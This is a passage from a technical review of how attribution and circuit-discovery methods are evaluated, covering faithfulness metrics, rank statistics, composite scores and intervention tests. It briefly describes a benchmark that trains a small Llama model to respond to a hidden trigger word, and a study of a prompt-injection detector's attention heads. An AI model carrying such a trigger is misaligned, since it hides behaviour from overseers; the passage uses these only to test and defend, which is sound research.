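The example is an invented model with four features, each either on or off. Its output is 20 when all four are on, and switching off one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. When only two features are on, the outputs include 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4.

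The table compares three explanations, using the top two features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Attributions to features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The attributions in the top row match the four single-feature effects exactly, so their infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone give an output of 1, so sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three. Features 2 and 3 alone give the best sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the output most because it leaves only features 1 and 2.

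Every number in the table is exact, so neither more data nor a better baseline would remove the disagreement. The example depends on strong interactions between features. If the model only added up the features' effects, the top row would rank first on all three criteria. The example doesn't show how often such reversals happen in real models.

Shanklin and colleagues break each faithfulness metric into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They reconstruct eight existing metrics this way. Infidelity tests an explanation as a prediction of output changes, while comprehensiveness tests it as a list of features that the output depends on. An attribution map alone doesn't show which of these claims is intended, so requiring faithfulness in general doesn't determine which metric is right.

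### Average ranks and critical differences

A leaderboard can also rank methods whose results are too close to tell apart. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on models that read documents by combining text, layout and images. It covered three tasks, eight datasets, four models and 17 metrics. Only a few methods performed consistently across all the criteria, and occlusion was the most faithful and interpretable overall. In LATEC, however, occlusion's median faithfulness rank on images was only 10 out of 17.

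The two benchmarks differ in more than the type of data. DocXEval sums attributions within each word or image patch before scoring them, so that all methods explain the same units. It then divides each word's total by its number of tokens, the pieces the model splits text into. A three-token word with an attribution of 0.4 per token therefore gets 0.4 instead of 1.2 and ranks below a one-token word with 0.5. Occlusion may benefit when a metric removes the same kinds of units that occlusion does, as happened under region perturbation in LATEC.

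To limit out-of-distribution effects, Saifullah and colleagues chose baselines by replacing random units with each candidate and measuring the model's performance. Picard and colleagues' results suggest a risk in this method, because a baseline that hardly harms performance may leave the units' information in place.

To decide whether differences in average rank are larger than chance, researchers often use a critical-difference test. They rank the methods on each dataset, average the ranks and check with a Friedman test whether the methods differ at all. The Nemenyi test then gives the smallest gap in average rank that counts as significant:

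critical difference = q · √(k(k + 1) / (6N)),

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets, and q allows for the many pairs that the test compares. For 13 methods and a 5% significance level, q is about 3.31. If eight datasets each supply one ranking, the critical difference is 3.31 · √(182/48), or about 6.5 places.

Suppose methods A, B and C have average ranks of 2.5, 6.0 and 9.5. A is significantly better than C, but the test can't separate B from either. Ranking them 2nd, 6th and 9th would suggest far more precision than the data support, so overlapping tiers would be more accurate. A tie in this test means only that the data don't show a difference, not that the methods are equally good.

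Adding datasets helps slowly. Separating two of the 13 methods that are one place apart would take more than 330 datasets. Choosing one pair to compare before seeing the results helps more, because q falls to 1.96 and a gap of 3.8 places is enough with the same eight datasets.

The test assumes the rankings are independent. Four models tested on eight datasets don't give 32 independent rankings, because models often behave alike on the same data. Using metrics instead of datasets as the repeated cases violates the assumption even more, since pixel flipping, insertion and deletion are closely related. The test also accounts only for variation in the data it uses, so a lead that is significant with a black baseline may disappear with a grey one.

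### When agreement or disagreement comes from the data

Metrics can seem to agree just because some datasets are easier to explain than others. In this invented example, higher is better on both metrics:

| Dataset | Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy | B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard | A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard | B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation between the metrics is 0.95 across all four rows, even though metric 1 ranks A above B on both datasets and metric 2 ranks B above A. Users choose between methods for a given model and dataset, so anyone using correlations to justify a leaderboard should calculate them separately for each model and dataset.

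The data can also change which method is really better. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) rebuild a model's predictions from an explanation by adding up the effects it gives for each feature. They score the explanation by the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the rebuilt predictions reproduce on new data. They tested four model families on 13 real datasets and nine synthetic designs.

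The methods included SHAP and partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction at each value of one feature while the others vary as they do in the data. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence when features were independent, but it did best on real data with dependent features.

For example, suppose a model multiplies two features that always have the same value, which is −1, 0 or 1 equally often. The model predicts 1 when the features are −1 or 1, and 0 when they are 0.

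- Partial dependence fixes one feature and averages over the other, whose mean is 0. Both curves are therefore flat at 0, and they reproduce none of the variation.
- SHAP divides the difference between each prediction and the average of 2/3 equally between the features. Each gets 1/6 when the prediction is 1 and −1/3 when it is 0. Adding these values to 2/3 gives back the exact predictions.

If the features were independent, both methods would give flat curves for this model. The reversal occurs because the methods handle dependent features differently, and averaging over all datasets would hide this difference.

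SHAP gives separate values for each case, so Selbæk and Hammer turn these into curves for their measure by averaging within 20 bins per feature. They acknowledge that they did not vary the number of bins. They did check that the averaging alone could not explain the results, since applying it directly to the model's predictions did worse than every explanation method.

### Causes of reversal and their remedies

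When two leaderboards disagree, the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The metrics measure different things | Each metric gives the same ranking on new data, but the metrics disagree | Choose the metric that fits the use, or publish separate rankings |
| One metric has arbitrary settings | The ranking changes when only a setting changes, such as the baseline | Justify the setting, or vary it and report the range of ranks |
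| The gaps are within noise | The ranking changes between samples with all settings fixed | Collect more data, or report ties |

Checking for noise first is sensible, because a reversal between tied methods needs no further explanation. Noise is an unlikely cause in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026), which applies eight metrics to methods that attribute a model's uncertainty, rather than its prediction, to input features. Most of the metrics ranked the methods consistently across samples, but the paper still concludes that no single metric is sufficient. Its framework also averages the metrics into an overall score for each method, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

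The same diagnosis applies when researchers use attribution methods to rank models. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) fine-tuned three chest X-ray classifiers and measured how much the areas highlighted before and after fine-tuning overlapped. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 (a Jaccard overlap of 0.78 versus 0.70), but with Grad-CAM++ the order reversed (0.64 versus 0.69). The comparison used 2,430 images and all the differences between architectures were statistically significant, so more images probably wouldn't remove the reversal.

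Some metrics should be dropped instead of reconciled with the others, because averaging them with better metrics would not fix them. Saifullah and colleagues judged monotonicity and one version of infidelity unreliable. Selbæk and Hammer found that infidelity did not give a shuffled explanation a worse score, and that complexity and sparseness gave deliberately damaged explanations better scores than intact ones.

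### Overall rankings and rankings for a purpose

This evidence can be read as showing that no overall ranking of attribution methods is warranted. In LATEC, no method ranks high on every criterion and data type. Even without measurement error, a different method can win on each of the criteria that Shanklin and colleagues compare. Elangovan and Ting cite a study by Duan and colleagues in which the order of eight methods varied markedly with the architecture, dataset and evaluation setting. On this reading, a method's leaderboard position mostly reflects the weights and mix of tests that the leaderboard's builders chose.

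Another interpretation is that a ranking can be sound if it states what it is for. LATEC's rankings mostly held across datasets and architectures within one data type, and LIME's faithfulness on images was weak on nearly every metric. Much of the disagreement no longer matters to a user who has fixed the data type, the baseline and the claim that an explanation should support.

But the purpose doesn't always settle every choice. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices stating the principal reasons for a refusal that US lenders must send when they deny credit. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently.

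A method based on Shapley values splits the joint effect of credit history and credit use into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs the factors ranked by the effect of correcting each one alone. That ranking fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing.

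The second reading is more useful for research on model components, because the research often has a purpose specific enough to define a test. For example, a team that wants a circuit containing 1% of a model's connections can compare how faithful each method's circuits are at that size, using the same replacement values the team will use later. A method could lead the MIB leaderboard and still be a poor choice for this team, because large circuits dominate the leaderboard's score.

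## Testing whether a stable score is also right

A robust ranking can still be wrong if its signals share an error. To find out whether it is right, a researcher has to compare it with something outside the score.

### Agreement that comes from a shared error

P and Q are the two components from the earlier example that can each replace the other. Each has an activation of 1, and their sum is capped at 1. A third component, R, separately adds 0.3 to the output. The comparison value for every component is zero.

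| Component | Gradient times activation | Zero ablation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Any positively weighted composite of gradient times activation and zero ablation ranks R first, because R scores higher than P and Q on both measures. But removing P and Q together lowers the output by 1, while removing R lowers it by only 0.3.

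Adding integrated gradients would not correct the ranking if all three signals were weighted equally. The signals all measure a change in the output, so they need no scaling, and R would still lead 0.30 to 0.17. P and Q would overtake R only if integrated gradients got more than 60% of the weight.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in small, hand-built networks. In one test, some input features cancelled the effect of others. This reduced the gradients to zero, so integrated gradients, input times gradient and DeepLIFT (which compares activations with those on a reference input) gave no credit to either feature in a conflicting pair. All three methods had a mean squared error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for Shapley value sampling, which tries many combinations of features.

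### Predicting the effects of interventions

The most direct test is to predict what an intervention will do and then carry it out. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use this test for a method called COAR:

1. Ablate many random sets of components and record the model's output each time.
2. Fit one score per component, so that the scores of the remaining components add up to the output as closely as possible (plus a constant).
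3. Draw new random sets, predict the output for each and correlate the predictions with the actual outputs.

For an image classifier with 2,306 filters, COAR fitted the scores for each image on 50,000 sets, each containing 10% of the filters. It predicted the effects of new ablations better than scores from ablating one component at a time and several gradient-based scores. It also did so for set sizes not used in the fitting.

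Ablating components in sets can reveal errors that single ablations miss. Based on their single effects, removing both P and Q should change nothing, but it lowers the output by 1. A random set of 10% of the components contains both P and Q only about 1% of the time, though, so this error would barely lower the overall correlation. Researchers should therefore also test sets they choose deliberately, such as the shortlist together with components that might replace its members.

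Each COAR score describes one input, and its test uses new sets of components on the same input. A composite that summarises a whole task also has to work on new inputs. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses 1,000 sentences to calculate how strongly each component influences later parts of a language model. It then blocks that influence and measures the damage on held-out text. Within each layer, the correlation between score and damage was 0.72 to 0.96 in every size of Pythia model tested. Comparing components within a layer is sensible because a score could otherwise do well just by separating important layers from unimportant ones.

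### When ablation is both ingredient and judge

If a composite score includes ablation effects, testing it by ablating its top components is partly circular. Suppose a composite averages standardised ablation effects with pure noise of the same variance. It will correlate with those effects at 1/√2, or about 0.71, which looks like a successful validation.

Suppose half the variance in the measured effects is specific to the sample of prompts. On new prompts, the composite's correlation with the ablation effects drops to 0.35, while the original ablation effects alone correlate at 0.50. Testing on new prompts and comparing the composite with the single signal together show that the second ingredient is useless.

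The split should cover everything that comes from the data, including replacement values. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied a network model of the fruit fly's visual system. Replacing a connection's signal with its average over the same stimulus leaked information about that stimulus, so the main tests used averages from other stimuli. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* also takes its replacement means from a separate part of the data.

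New prompts cannot reveal the error about P and Q, which requires a different kind of intervention.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same ablation, new prompts | A score fitted to one sample of prompts | Components that can replace each other |
| Another replacement value | Effects that depend on setting activations to zero | Components that can replace each other |
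| Ablation of whole sets | Components that can replace each other | Effects of raising an activation |
| Steering | Whether raising or lowering an activation works as intended | The effect of complete removal |

A different intervention can also measure a different quantity, so a score that does poorly against it isn't necessarily wrong. Dhawan replaced the signal of each of the fly model's 604 classes of connections with a held-out average and measured the effect. Edge attribution patching had a Spearman correlation of 0.872 with these effects when its formula assumed the same replacement, but only 0.126 when it assumed replacement with zero. Both versions still identified the important connections well, with AUCs of 0.970 and 0.933, so the mismatch mainly affected the full ranking.

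The result also depends on how much of the input the intervention covers. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) tests whether a model that reads heart ultrasound videos uses the ventricle. Ablating the ventricle in two annotated frames led to the opposite conclusion from ablating it in the whole clip.

The main test of a score should therefore be the experiment that defines its target, with other interventions reported separately. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports several checks side by side because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computes attributions for a probe, a separate predictor that reads a language model's features. As a further safeguard, it tests the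 attributions by ablating and steering those features and measuring how the language model itself changes.

A researcher with 300 prompts could compute the signals on 100, set the weights on another 100 and keep the last 100 for the final test. If the score uses results from zero-ablating components one at a time, the final test could instead replace whole sets of components with their activations from contrasting inputs.

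### Models with known answers

Researchers can also test a score on models they built to work in a known way. XAI-Units pairs synthetic datasets with handcrafted networks that each have one kind of behaviour, such as interacting features or a logical AND. These tests can also expose faulty software. A popular library's version of DeepLIFT gave large attributions to features that could not affect the prediction, with an error of 62.9. The error fell to 0 when Lee and colleagues applied the method as its inventors recommend. Varying the composite's weights would not have revealed this fault, because every version of the composite would have used the same faulty values.

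But the known answers often depend on a convention. Suppose feature 1 adds 2 to the output, and feature 2 cancels this but does nothing on its own. Lee and colleagues remove feature 2 first, so the correct attributions are 2 for feature 1 and −2 for feature 2. Removing feature 1 first would make both 0, which matches the gradient methods' results. XAI-Units defines most of its answers by setting features to zero, so a composite that includes zero ablation has an advantage.

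The benchmark's text test avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains a rare trigger word, so a good method should give that word most of the credit. They made two versions and trained one more aggressively to respond to the trigger.

| | Milder training | Aggressive training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on maths problems (50% before training) | 51% | 8% |
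| Trigger's share of attribution: feature ablation | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

The methods rank in the same order in both versions of the model, but they identify the trigger clearly only in the version that lost most of its ability to do maths and is therefore less realistic.

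For circuits, the comparable benchmark is InterpBench. Most of its cases start with a short program, which a compiler turns into the weights of a transformer. Researchers then train a second transformer to use the same circuit with more natural weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) added eight cases and split the collection into 25 for choosing settings and 16 for the final test, keeping related cases in the same group. The same split would work for a composite score, with its weights fitted on the 25 cases and tested on the 16.

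Success on known circuits may not carry over to ordinary models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of EAP-IG. The version that averages gradients along a path between activations recovered the known circuits in InterpBench better than the version that uses a path between inputs (0.81 versus 0.71). But on 11 combinations of ordinary models and tasks, the version based on inputs found better-performing circuits in nine and tied in one. The tests also differ in what they measure, since the InterpBench test checks whether a method finds the right connections and the test on ordinary models checks how well the resulting circuit performs.

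Bayat Makou and colleagues mention the same concern about transfer, and Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer. Testing against known answers is therefore more useful for rejecting a composite score than for confirming one.

### Gain over the best single signal

A composite can pass these tests and still be no better than one of its components. The plain average by Mondorf and colleagues only matched the best single gradient-based method. Adding edge pruning helped, but partly because of tuning. They tuned only edge pruning, separately for each model and task, and the options they list allow 17,496 configurations. It is fairer to compare the full combination with tuned edge pruning alone. The combination was ahead on all three pairs of model and task, by 0.06, 0.17 and 0.03 on scores of 2.43, 1.88 and 1.19. If the two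 methods were equally good, the combination would still have a one in eight chance of winning all three.

Each single signal should get as many tuning attempts as the composite, because a longer search can find settings that really are better, and testing on held-out data does not remove that advantage. Tan and colleagues did this when they tested whether passing information between a circuit's connections helps. They removed that part of their method and tuned the reduced version with the same kind of search. Its median AUC on the held-out cases was 0.926, compared with 0.946 for the full method. Arora and colleagues likewise retuned older methods instead of copying published results.

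The number of composites compared also matters. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that estimates from a fixed sample can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go. For example, if ten composites are equally good and their test scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score will typically be about 0.08 above the average by chance alone. The researcher needs new data to measure that composite's real performance.

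### The Influence Score for attention heads

In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) compare a composite with its parts. They study a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injections, which are inputs designed to manipulate a language model. For each attention head, the score is

S = Δ · C · α.

- Δ is the head's direct push towards one of the two answers. It is positive for "injection" and negative for "benign".
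- C is the head's share of its layer's attention output.
- α is the layer's share of the contributions from all attention layers.

A head with Δ = 2, C = 0.3 and α = 0.1 scores 0.06, while one with Δ = −4, C = 0.1 and α = 0.2 scores −0.08. The size of a head's output can affect this product more than once, because a larger output usually comes with both a larger Δ and a larger C.

To test the score, Bouger and colleagues chose six heads that were dominant when the model correctly detected attacks and six that were dominant when it correctly accepted benign prompts. They repeated the selection with Δ alone and with C alone, then ablated each set of heads. F1, an accuracy measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms, was about 0.912 before ablation. Negative numbers in the last column mean fewer false alarms.

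| Heads dominant for | Selected by | Fall in F1 | Extra missed attacks | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Combined score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| Attacks | Direction (Δ) | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Attacks | Contribution (C) | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Benign prompts | Combined score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Benign prompts | Direction (Δ) | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
| Benign prompts | Contribution (C) | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

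Bouger and colleagues conclude that combining direction and contribution causes the largest loss of performance. This is true for attacks, but direction alone causes a larger loss for benign prompts. Summed over both groups, the drop in F1 is 0.023 for the combined score, 0.024 for direction and 0.016 for contribution, so the combined score is no better overall than direction alone.

The combined score and direction differ by 96 missed attacks in one group and 135 in the other, and each score misses fewer attacks in one of the groups. If few predictions changed from wrong to right, the standard error of each difference is only about 20, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain either difference.

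Heads chosen for benign prompts should arguably be judged by their effect on benign prompts. By that measure, the combined score does better than direction, but its heads cause only nine extra false alarms among about 20,400 benign prompts that the model had classified correctly, compared with eight for contribution alone. The same six heads cause 138 extra missed attacks, so they hardly seem specific to benign decisions.

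Bouger and colleagues report no results for six random heads or for prompts that weren't used in the selection. They acknowledge that Δ compares a head's output directly with the final layer's answer direction, although earlier layers represent information differently. The experiment shows that the selected heads have some effect, but not that the product is better than its parts. A stronger test would vary the number of heads, add random heads from the same layers as a control and use new prompts.

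### The Attribution Impossibility

Some pairs have no correct order that would hold in every retrained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove this for rankings of input features under collinearity, which means that features are strongly correlated. They define three properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature 1 a higher attribution than feature 2, the ranking puts feature 1 higher.
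- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair in order, without ties.

Suppose a lender trains the same kind of credit model twice, with different random seeds. Annual income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so a model can rely more on either one.

| | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
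| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A complete ranking has to put one feature first. If it puts income first, stability requires the same order for model 2, where it is unfaithful. Putting the debt ratio first is unfaithful to model 1. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions across many retrained models, because this reduces independent training noise. In a simulation with correlated features, the order of two features differed between runs in 16% to 19% of cases with single models and in 3% to 4% with averages of 25 models.

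Like other averages across models, the result doesn't describe any particular model. It also leaves out the order of features that play the same role, which loses one bit of information for two such features and log₂(5!) = 6.9 bits for five. But this order is random anyway, since it changes with the training seed.

Such features should be tied because any fixed order would contradict half of the models. Averages over 25 models are almost never exactly equal, so sorting by them would still produce an arbitrary order. Caraker and colleagues therefore divide the mean difference between two features by its standard error and treat the pair as tied if the ratio is between −1.96 and 1.96. For example, a mean difference of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.20 across 25 models gives 0.02 / (0.20/√25) = 0.5, so the pair is tied.

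Ties solve the problem only if faithfulness means never reversing a model's order of two features. Under the strict definition above, a tie is also unfaithful to any model that gives the two features different attributions. This definition conflicts with stability even without completeness, because when models disagree on the order, a single ranking would have to put each feature above the other. Caraker and colleagues use the weaker definition when they measure unfaithfulness, so they don't count ties as unfaithful.

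The theorem also assumes that some retrained models rank the pair in opposite orders, which correlation alone doesn't guarantee. Caraker and colleagues derive this for the case where both features play the same role in the data and random training favours neither. If only one of two correlated features affects the outcome, enough data may lead every good model to rank that feature first. The theorem also doesn't apply if training always produces the same model.

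Researchers who study the components of one fixed network can also avoid the conflict, since their ranking doesn't have to hold for retrained networks. But the same argument applies to constructions, which is why a partial order leaves two heads unordered when reasonable constructions disagree about which ranks higher.

### Choosing between two equally robust composites

When two composites are equally stable, a researcher can choose between them as follows:

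1. **Check that they have the same target.** If one estimates the effect of removal and the other usefulness for steering, choose the one that fits the purpose.
2. **Fix the test in advance.** Choose the intervention, the size of the shortlist and the smallest improvement that would matter.
3. **Tune equally.** Give each composite and each single signal the same number of attempts.
4. **Test all of them on the same new prompts.** Include random components as a control, and resample the prompts to get an interval for each difference.
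5. **Prefer the simpler score unless the evidence is clear.** Choose a more complex one only if the whole interval for its advantage is above the smallest improvement that would matter.

For example, suppose a team removes the ten heads that each score ranks highest. The logit difference falls by 2.1 with a four-signal composite, 1.9 with a two-signal composite and 1.8 with the best single signal, compared with 0.3 when random heads are removed. The team decided in advance that an improvement below 0.1 would not matter. If the interval for the four-signal composite's advantage over the two-signal one runs from −0.1 to 0.5, the team should prefer the two-signal composite. If the interval for that composite's advantage over the single signal runs from −0.2 to 0.4, the team should use the single signal.
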